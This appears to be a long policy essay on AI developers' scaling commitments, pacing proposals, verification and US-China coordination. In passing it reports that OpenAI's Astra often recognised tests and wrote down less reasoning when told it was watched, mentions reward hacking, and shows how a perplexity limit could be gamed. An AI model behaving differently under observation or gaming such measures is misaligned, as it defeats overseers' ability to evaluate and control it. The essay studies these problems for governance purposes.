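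A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. It crosses the threshold if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also does so if AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the pace means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain.

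Anthropic now considers that threshold met. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) quotes a 10 November amendment to the company's share prospectus, which bases this decision on Anthropic's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because only the earlier one is about a single model, while the amendment is about where the research is going. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought METR's findings showed that the company had already crossed the threshold.

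Anthropic therefore plausibly meets half of the trigger in the first case, since it expects to have a highly capable model. It doesn't seem to meet the other half, because clear evidence that neither OpenAI nor Google will soon have such a model would be hard to find. Both are close behind on public tests, and little is publicly known about their unreleased models. Even with that evidence, Anthropic would have to delay only while its lead lasted, so a three-month lead would require a delay of at most about three months.

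The second case doesn't apply if even one competitor is careless. Suppose OpenAI and Google had excellent safeguards, but xAI was about to develop a highly capable model without them. Anthropic would have no duty under this case to match OpenAI and Google, even though they had done what Anthropic recommends. The Future of Life Institute gave no company better than a D+ for existential safety in 2026, so the case probably doesn't apply today.

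The third case is the easiest to trigger, because it doesn't require a highly capable model or good behaviour from everyone. If OpenAI developed a better way to monitor its agents, Anthropic would have to try to match it. Williams and Freund welcome this as support for a race to the top and hope other companies will copy it. But the safeguards that matter most may be expensive, and a long delay before release could cost Anthropic more than it would cost a rival with other income. Anthropic could then say that it couldn't adopt the measure at a comparable cost.

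Anthropic decides whether any of the triggers applies, and concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information and have to use its best judgement. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who oversees the policy, approve the Risk Reports and the decisions that follow from them. An outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that the public can't assess the danger, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and the company may publish the new version on the day it takes effect. It issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026.

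In a close race with at least one careless competitor, neither promise to delay applies. Anthropic still has its unconditional plans, and it writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing if that would make its models safer. Since April the policy has also stated that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit, which was already true. The argument from less careful developers describes this same kind of race, so Appendix A requires delay only when competitors are either far behind or careful, which is when the argument is weak.

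### Marginal risk

Anthropic also has a procedure for going ahead when it thinks the danger from the whole industry is high. The procedure lets it rely partly on "marginal risk analysis", which it defines as arguing that its own systems add relatively little to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Calling those risks unavoidable assumes premise 1, that others will go ahead whatever Anthropic does.

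A Risk Report that uses this reasoning must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. If the reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk.

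If every company counts only its own marginal risk, some of the total danger goes uncounted. Suppose five companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 41%, but each company, taking the other four as given, adds only 6.6 percentage points. The five contributions sum to about 33 points, so roughly eight points don't appear in any company's calculation. Each company's contribution also looks smaller the more dangerous the others are. If the other four each had a 20% chance instead, the fifth would add only 4.1 points with the same system.

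### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI added a similar condition to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer builds or releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that the other developer has done this, and judge that lowering the requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

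These terms are stricter in some ways than Anthropic's. OpenAI starts from the stronger safeguards and has to justify lowering them, much as Anthropic had to before version 3.0, and it can't lower them all the way to a careless rival's level. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, and a rival's safeguards are hard to measure from outside.

Google DeepMind set a looser condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It argued that some safeguards do society much less good unless all relevant developers adopt them. It called those safeguards recommendations for the industry and wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it didn't list steps it would have to take before falling short of the protocols. So by April 2025, all three leading developers had said publicly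 that competitors' conduct might affect their own precautions.

OpenAI made an almost opposite promise in its Charter, published in April 2018. It worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence would become a race without time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building it before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would be settled in case-by-case agreements, but OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

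Under this promise, a rival's progress is a reason to hold back. Helping a careful leader is also one of the alternatives that premise 5 has to rule out, and it would reduce the number of developers in the race. The time limit may no longer matter much, since Cotra's naive extrapolation has superintelligence arriving within a year. It would be harder for OpenAI to accept that Anthropic, Google or someone else is both close to success and trustworthy enough to win, because developers that began out of distrust of one another are unlikely to agree on that. In November 2026 OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic for first place.

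### How two developers can release each other

When two developers both have conditions like these, each can give the other a reason to lower its safeguards. Suppose Magma and one rival both start with safeguards worth 10 points. Under a rule roughly like OpenAI's, each may lower its safeguards if the other's are weaker, as long as its own stay one point higher. If each can see the other's true level, neither lowers its safeguards, because the two are equal.

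Now suppose each developer underestimates the other's safeguards by two points, because some of those safeguards are secret. Each sees an 8, concludes that its rival has fallen short, and drops to 9. Each then sees a 7 and drops to 8. After five rounds both are at 5, and both still believe they are the more careful developer. OpenAI's requirement to confirm a rival's conduct rigorously would stop this decline if the company could meet it. Outside examiners with access to both developers could also stop it.

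A condition based on predictions can fail even faster. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was merely about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. If Magma and its rival both have that rule, Magma can lower its safeguards because it expects the rival to be careless. If the rival then lowers its own safeguards because Magma did, Magma's prediction comes true even though both companies have followed their policies.

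Version 3.0 creates a different problem. If each developer promises strong safeguards only once the other has them, both can keep their promises forever while their safeguards stay lax, unless one goes first. Company policies like these set up a trust game, in which the outcome depends on where the developers start. If both instead start with strict safeguards and the option to relax them, they will stay strict until one loses confidence in the other.

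When one company makes a safety commitment, a competitor can follow. Altman quickly matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. But a company can let in evaluators without losing its place in the race, so this commitment is easier to match than a long delay.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

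Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke important promises but was right to admit it. He reasons that if the company was never going to pause, saying so in advance is more honest than quietly changing the policy just before a release. But people had relied on the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their systems from state-backed hackers.

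Habryka also cites an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic plainly hadn't read the policy. Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy set clear conditions, not that they would never change.

Drake Thomas, who also works at Anthropic, thinks Habryka reads too much into that exchange. But he accepts that the first policy and many employees' statements made the commitments sound much firmer than they were, which he calls poor judgement, including on his own part. He also says that discussion of something like version 3.0 was widely visible to staff as early as January 2025, 13 months before it took effect. During those months, the public was relying on a promise that people at the company were considering replacing.

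Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh objects that a commitment is meant to be something people can rely on when circumstances are unfavourable. He says Anthropic and its staff used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider regulation. Thomas agrees that the policy played some part in recruitment, but replies that Anthropic meant its voluntary rules to make binding regulation more likely by showing that the voluntary ones worked.

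The 2024 exception is a partial defence, since it showed that competition could change what Anthropic did. But Anthropic could use the exception only if another developer had passed a threshold or was about to. The justification was that Anthropic would then add little extra risk. As Mowshowitz points out, the new policy lets Anthropic cross a threshold first, even if the extra risk is large.

### Whether pausing alone would help

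Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, was not at Anthropic when it made the original promise and had long treated the policy as less binding than many colleagues did. He argues that a company can't know years in advance which safeguards it will need, so it may bind itself to the wrong ones. For example, no company can currently meet the strongest standard for protecting weights. He also doesn't think Anthropic should slow down just because it can't prevent theft of its weights, even after AI has greatly accelerated research.

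This is a good argument against promising to meet a standard that nobody can meet, but it doesn't rule out every unconditional promise. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or require its board to approve any model above a certain capability level. These commitments wouldn't depend on what competitors do or take Anthropic out of the race.

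Jared Kaplan gave a more direct defence in an interview with TIME. He said Anthropic felt that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for it to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The scenario he described, in which others go ahead and Anthropic adds no risk of its own, is probably rare, because a dangerous model usually adds some risk even when others are dangerous, as in the example with five companies. His broader point is premise 4, that the good Anthropic does by staying outweighs the risk it adds, and the evidence for that is mostly guesswork.

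Williams and Freund broadly accept the collective action problem, but they see a benefit to pausing that Kaplan leaves out. A pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and it could have pushed others to act. Calling the risk unacceptable in a report while defending the model's release would not have the same effect. They were less troubled than some critics by the loss of the promise, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to keep it.

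They were most positive about the Risk Reports, which cover unreleased models and explain why the company is going ahead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its case on misalignment claim by claim and lists ways it could be wrong, including that the models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. This openness allowed METR to review the report and publicly question whether Anthropic was right about its early-warning threshold. However, if a model crosses a threshold without adequate safeguards, the new policy might lead only to a worrying report, whereas the old one should have led to a pause.

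The Roadmap has also produced some results. One goal was a method that could find ways around the company's biological and chemical weapons filters as well as everyone in its bug bounty programme combined. The programme pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal and graded its own work, and Williams and Freund see this as the weakness of the whole arrangement. Chris Painter of METR worries that, without a fixed threshold that stops development, the danger could rise so gradually that no single moment causes alarm.

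### What dropping the promise did to cooperation

Mowshowitz expects the change to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety, and to encourage those who want to go ahead regardless. Williams and Freund likewise fear that others will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like Risk Reports. The change also damages trust, because a rival offered a new conditional promise can reasonably ask what Anthropic will do when keeping it becomes difficult.

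Some supporters of version 3.0 thought there was little cooperation left to damage. The safety researcher davidad said that voluntary slowdowns had been a nice idea in 2024, when they might have led to a multinational agreement, but that this was no longer plausible and racing was now the right move. Sam Bowman of Anthropic said the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be. But within about seven months Anthropic's main rivals had backed Amodei's call for a slower pace, if only in words, which suggests that people gave up on cooperation too early.

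The companies also paused in 2026 although no promise required them to. Altman said that the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Both companies had just suffered alarming accidents, so these pauses are weak evidence of what either would do in response to a forecast alone. Anthropic's later decision to postpone its next model is better evidence, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

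These decisions count somewhat against the view that a company can't realistically stop unless others do, but the pauses were short. Mowshowitz has promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever takes an extended pause that significantly hurts its own interests, and six weeks probably doesn't qualify. Anthropic's waiting period is also short. The company will wait 14 days on its own, less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for developers in general.

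Amodei has made one promise that doesn't mention competitors. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this, or how he would find out if he were wrong. The promise is also in tension with marginal risk analysis. If Anthropic decided that no one could build AI safely, the promise would require it to stop, but the policy would still let it argue that its own models added little to the danger.

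Leaders at all three companies have said that governments must be part of the solution. Semafor reported in February that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested no single company could slow down without regulators. In June, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Williams and Freund had already argued that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. In November, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Amodei partly addressed that criticism by proposing a law with compulsory audits and speed limits.

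## Agreements to slow down together

Premise 5 is that a careful developer has no better option than building. If the other builders would slow down whenever Magma did, an agreement to slow down together would be a better option. "Others will build it anyway" would then be true only while there was no such agreement. In a trust game, developers who would all rather go slowly still race if they doubt one another, so the agreement would have to give each of them good reason to think the others were keeping it.

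Many people in the industry say they want to slow down together. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). OpenAI argues that shared standards would let progress continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Mint, *‘People must remain in control of future’*). But when Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's September call for a slower pace, he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Each company would then still be free to use its strongest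 models to build stronger ones.

Amodei might not want a full pause even if everyone joined it. He gives three reasons for rejecting one: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely. Only the first depends on what others do. Mowshowitz and the writer Scott Alexander have both asked him whether he would favour an indefinite pause that bound all the relevant parties. If he would not favour one, less careful rivals are only part of Anthropic's reason for building.

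### What the parties have to settle

Suppose Magma and its two closest rivals agree to slow down for a year. They first have to decide what to limit. A limit on releases would leave them free to use their best models in research, and a limit on computing power would leave them free to look for more efficient training methods. Each company also needs to see whether the others are complying, because one that cheated could end the year ahead.

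Developers that agree to a one-year limit also have to decide who is bound by it and how to respond to everyone else. An outsider three months behind would catch up well before the year ended. The members could ask governments to deny it chips, or they could agree to drop the limit if an outsider came close. Under the second rule, a single reckless outsider could end the agreement, so its terms would include the argument that developers should build advanced AI because less careful ones will.

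US antitrust law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to hold back their products can break it even if their motives are good. According to *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* in The New Indian Express, Amodei wants the government to grant a waiver so that companies can agree on limits. A law that set the same limit for every company would avoid the problem, since the companies would not need an agreement with each other.

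Either way, the limit could protect the companies already in front. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that established companies can afford heavy regulation and newcomers can't. This is a drawback whatever Amodei's motives are, because rules that slow the leaders also burden anyone trying to overtake them. Exempting weaker models would help small companies, but a newcomer would still have to pay for compliance as it approached the frontier.

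### Amodei's three steps

Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" loosely modeled on the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Amodei's September essay offers a more detailed plan with three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The steps need not happen strictly in order.

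*Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic's embedded evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops, and permissions mostly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. They would check whether the company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and considers them key to verifying any promise to slow down. For example, if Magma says it has stopped a training run, its rivals need someone inside the company who can confirm it.

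Anthropic and OpenAI have so far given evaluators incomplete access, and the evaluators' independence is also in question. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, and that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded. METR has publicly criticized Anthropic, which suggests that this connection has not silenced it. But an average of $200 million a year gives Accenture an obvious reason to keep Anthropic happy. The discussion in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* concludes that such arrangements won't survive without legislation.

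In the second step, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress. The third step has four levels of agreement between the United States and China. The two countries would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and could then require tests before powerful models are released. The third level is a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and the fourth is a full pause, which Amodei thinks is unlikely because it would be very hard to verify.

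### From principles to a law

In November Amodei proposed five principles for US legislation: risk assessments, compulsory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Government agencies or organisations they license would do the testing. Under the pacing principle, the government would block the training or deployment of models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

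Amodei suggests a speed limit under which developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. Suppose a company finishes a stronger model every 90 days and normally uses it for research immediately. With a 90-day wait, its researchers would always be using the previous model. AI would still speed up their work, but they would get each improvement one generation late.

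Amodei wants federal law to set minimum standards that states can add to, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees with both points, but doubts that the law would do much to constrain a company determined to get around it. For example, he doesn't know how anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game.

According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress was much weaker than the speed limit in Amodei's essay. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, but after it leaked, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise that part. Amodei's essay names no bill, sponsor or committee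 for the speed limit, so it is unclear how much of that proposal Anthropic will push for.

Anthropic's voluntary steps show how hard it is for outsiders to check a promise. Its six-week postponement of pre-training is probably real, because the company had already told investors about the delay and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But no outsider saw the original start date, and Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough for pre-training to begin. Its 14-day waiting period exempts alignment, security and safety research, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies.

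### OpenAI's limit on prediction

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) raised the possibility of a collective agreement to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year. It also proposed an international inspection authority like the one for nuclear energy, and suggested tracking computing power and energy use.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to measure progress. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p* over text it did not see in training, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between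 two equally likely tokens.

On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone, when they would set the next limit.

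On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman backed this idea and also called for limits on how much smarter than people AI becomes, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people might not be able to control something far beyond their understanding. The first limit should depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date.

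Developers already track loss closely, and it has kept falling while older benchmarks became too easy to be useful. A METR employee, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers loss a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. But developers use different training data and break text into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare. OpenAI's test set is its internal code, which rivals can't use.

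### Kaplan's reply

In Anthropic's reply of 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss measures a model after pre-training and misses what the model learns in the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for completing tasks well.

The difference can be large. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports these figures from Kaplan's post, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index:

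| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. It would also have given developers a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this dangerous because badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that developers could also spend the time under a limit finding better ways to train models. Capabilities might then jump when the limit was lifted.

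A company could also manipulate its score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a company could surely build an extremely capable model without using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly. Suppose its loss would otherwise be 0.70, and 1% of the tokens in the test contain a Z. If its developer trains it to give each of those tokens a probability of about 1 in 22,000, each contributes a loss of 10, and the average becomes

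0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 10 ≈ 0.79.

The model would seem to be well short of a limit at 0.75, though it had lost almost no useful ability. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on perplexity would do some good, but less than other pacing proposals. They would include it only alongside other measures.

Kaplan also prefers a combination. He would test finished models, measure how well they can evade monitoring, track how much AI speeds up research, use embedded auditors, and make developers wait before using a new model to build its successor. This would be harder to game than one number, but it would also be harder to write into an agreement, because the parties would have to decide what to do when the measures gave conflicting results.

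Both companies' proposals also depend on tests that models are learning to recognise. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A shared limit would need a rule for inconclusive tests, preferably one that counts them as failures.

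### Why a rate is harder to verify than missiles

Amodei's model for a speed limit on self-improvement is SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1970s to limit missile launchers. Satellites could count launchers, but The New Indian Express objects that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Countries have often limited only what they could monitor. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, for example, prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground, where they were hard to detect from a distance.

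Even an inspector inside the company would have trouble measuring the rate of progress. The inspector would have to compare models from different dates on tests that still challenged both, then estimate how much of the improvement came from AI. METR had Anthropic's cooperation for 11 weeks, and its estimate that progress was about twice as fast as before still had a wide range. If a treaty had allowed at most double the earlier pace, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic was complying. The problem is growing because the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

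Slow detection would also let a cheating developer's lead grow. The advantage from hiding one extra missile stays the same over time, but a developer that secretly works at twice the permitted pace gains a month on its rivals every month. If inspectors needed 11 weeks to catch it, it would be about two and a half months ahead, which is most of the lead that the best proprietary models now have over the best open-weight ones.

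Partial checks are more feasible. Governments can track advanced chips and the electricity that large data centres use, which would at least limit how much AI research a country could hide. But counting chips doesn't show what they are used for, and developers who train models efficiently can stay under a limit on computing power. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a limit at that level would not have covered them.

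Another option is to limit how much computing power a company uses to improve capabilities. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition of capabilities work that leaves companies free to use the rest of their computing power for serving customers and for narrowly defined safety work. Companies would have an incentive to relabel capabilities research as safety research, so Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than leave some capabilities work uncounted. An evaluator with access to a company's computing records could check its use of computing power more easily than its rate of progress.

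A waiting period would be even easier to verify. The evaluator would need to know when the company finished training a model and which research jobs used it after that. A company could falsify its records, but the evaluator would have a definite fact to check. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a useful precedent, because each side kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. Inspectors who stay can notice changes that a short visit would miss, though a government would probably be more reluctant to let foreigners into an AI company's research than to let them watch a factory gate.

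### Washington and Beijing

Within three days of Amodei's September essay, President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead in AI, "nothing else would matter". An official who holds that view will consider almost any limit on American companies too risky.

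On 29 September Trump and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, companies would monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight. It is voluntary and does not specify a common auditor or testing method. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

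Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord nevertheless gives the companies somewhere to negotiate, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Altman has suggested that they discuss perplexity there. The American proposals compare as follows:

| | Amodei's September plan | Amodei's proposed law | OpenAI's limits | White House accord |
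|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Unchecked progress | Models past set thresholds, and their use in research | Perplexity, with other measures | Nothing |
| How others can check | Embedded evaluators | Official testers and embedded evaluators | Published scores | Independent auditors |
| Who is bound | Companies in democracies, later China | US frontier companies | Developers that agree | Six signatories |
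| Those outside | Chip controls and measures against distillation | Chip controls on China | Not specified | Not specified |
| Competition law | Needs a waiver | A law sets the limits | Not addressed | Not addressed |

The US and Chinese governments have taken one step together. In a footnote, Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up an incident reporting hotline with China, announced around a state visit in September. A hotline can't verify that either country is keeping to a limit on how fast it develops AI, but if one country's AI agents attacked the other's computers, it could help the governments avoid mistaking an accident for an act of war. Regular reports of accidents might also convince officials on both sides that they face the same danger.

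Chinese commentators have been suspicious of the American proposals. Romero quotes the state-run Global Times, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and exclude China from global AI governance. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic's June proposal came days after the company reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation approaching $1 trillion.

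Global Times's criticism is partly right about the plan's effects. Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and stronger measures against distillation, and he thinks widening the American lead over the next three to five years could create room to negotiate limits. To Beijing, this could look like an offer to negotiate only after China has lost. The timing is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. The New Indian Express argues that greater fear of a catastrophe, rather than a shortage of chips, will lead China's leaders to stop racing. By its count, the essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

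### Whether a slowdown hands China the lead

Amodei accepts a limited version of the worry about China. In a passage Qian quotes, he writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. This argument would be decisive if Chinese developers kept the same pace whatever American companies did.

They probably wouldn't, because they learn so much from American models. ChinaTalk estimates that restricting American companies' computing power or their use of AI in research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If a step takes ten times as much, a company that gives up half its computing power falls behind by only about 0.3 of a step. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its companies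 without waiting for a deal with China. Lifland and colleagues likewise count slowing China among the benefits of a domestic slowdown, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less valuable secrets to steal.

These estimates are uncertain, and Chinese developers might do more of their own research if American progress slowed. But Qian argues that however good the estimates are, "get ahead first" can justify putting off regulation forever if no lead ever feels large enough. It can even justify speeding up recursive self-improvement, although the policy was meant to make a slowdown possible.

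### A halt instead of a speed limit

Some people think pacing is not enough. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because researchers could learn little about dangerous AI from models that weak. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do show deception and cheating, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

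Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on developing superintelligence. In their book they propose that countries put advanced chips under international monitoring, with a threshold as low as eight of the best chips from 2024, and be prepared to destroy illegal data centres by force. Mowshowitz also favours not building superintelligence, because he thinks every other plan he knows of either ends with AIs in charge or is at least as likely to fail. Even Boaz Barak's more hopeful plan, in which aligned AIs stay ahead of misaligned ones, would require a cap on the rate of progress, and he knows no good way to set one.

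A halt is easier to verify than a speed limit in one respect, because any large training run would be a violation. Inspectors would not have to judge whether progress was slightly more or slightly less than twice as fast as before. They would still have to distinguish training from ordinary use, unless the ban also closed the data centres. As training became more efficient, they would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. A halt is much harder politically, because governments would have to give up a technology they consider decisive and might have to attack a nuclear-armed country that refused. Rodriguez points out that a halt would not require people to give up the AI they already have. They could keep using existing models and finding new applications for them.

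### Developers outside the agreement

Open-weight developers could undermine a halt or a slowdown if only the leading companies took part. The American Conservative notes that Amodei's September essay does not mention open-source models, which the magazine considers possibly the greatest long-term competitive threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether open-weight developers would accept a cap on perplexity.

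Suppose the leaders stopped at their current level in January, when the best open-weight developer was three months behind. If that developer kept its pace, anyone with enough chips could download and run a model at the leaders' level in April, without the leaders' monitoring or safeguards. The open-weight developer would find it harder to go beyond that level, but the leaders would face growing pressure to restart as it caught up, and their customers might switch to the free model.

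A US law with capability thresholds could cover Amazon and any other American open-weight developer that came close to the frontier. It could not bind Moonshot or Z.ai, although it could restrict American companies that host their models or rent them chips. An American agreement alone could therefore slow the frontier for a while, but a long slowdown would probably need the Chinese government to hold its companies to the same limits.

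## Whether a worse alternative justifies taking the risk

Until an agreement binds every serious developer, a careful developer may face rivals who will build advanced AI whether or not it does. Suppose Magma faces such rivals and the first four premises hold, so that building lowers the total risk of catastrophe. Magma would still be exposing billions of people to a danger it created, without asking them, because someone else would otherwise expose them to a greater one. Philosophers have argued about this excuse for decades, often using weapons as the example.

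### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known case comes from Bernard Williams's part of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and can't find work, so his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without such scruples who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

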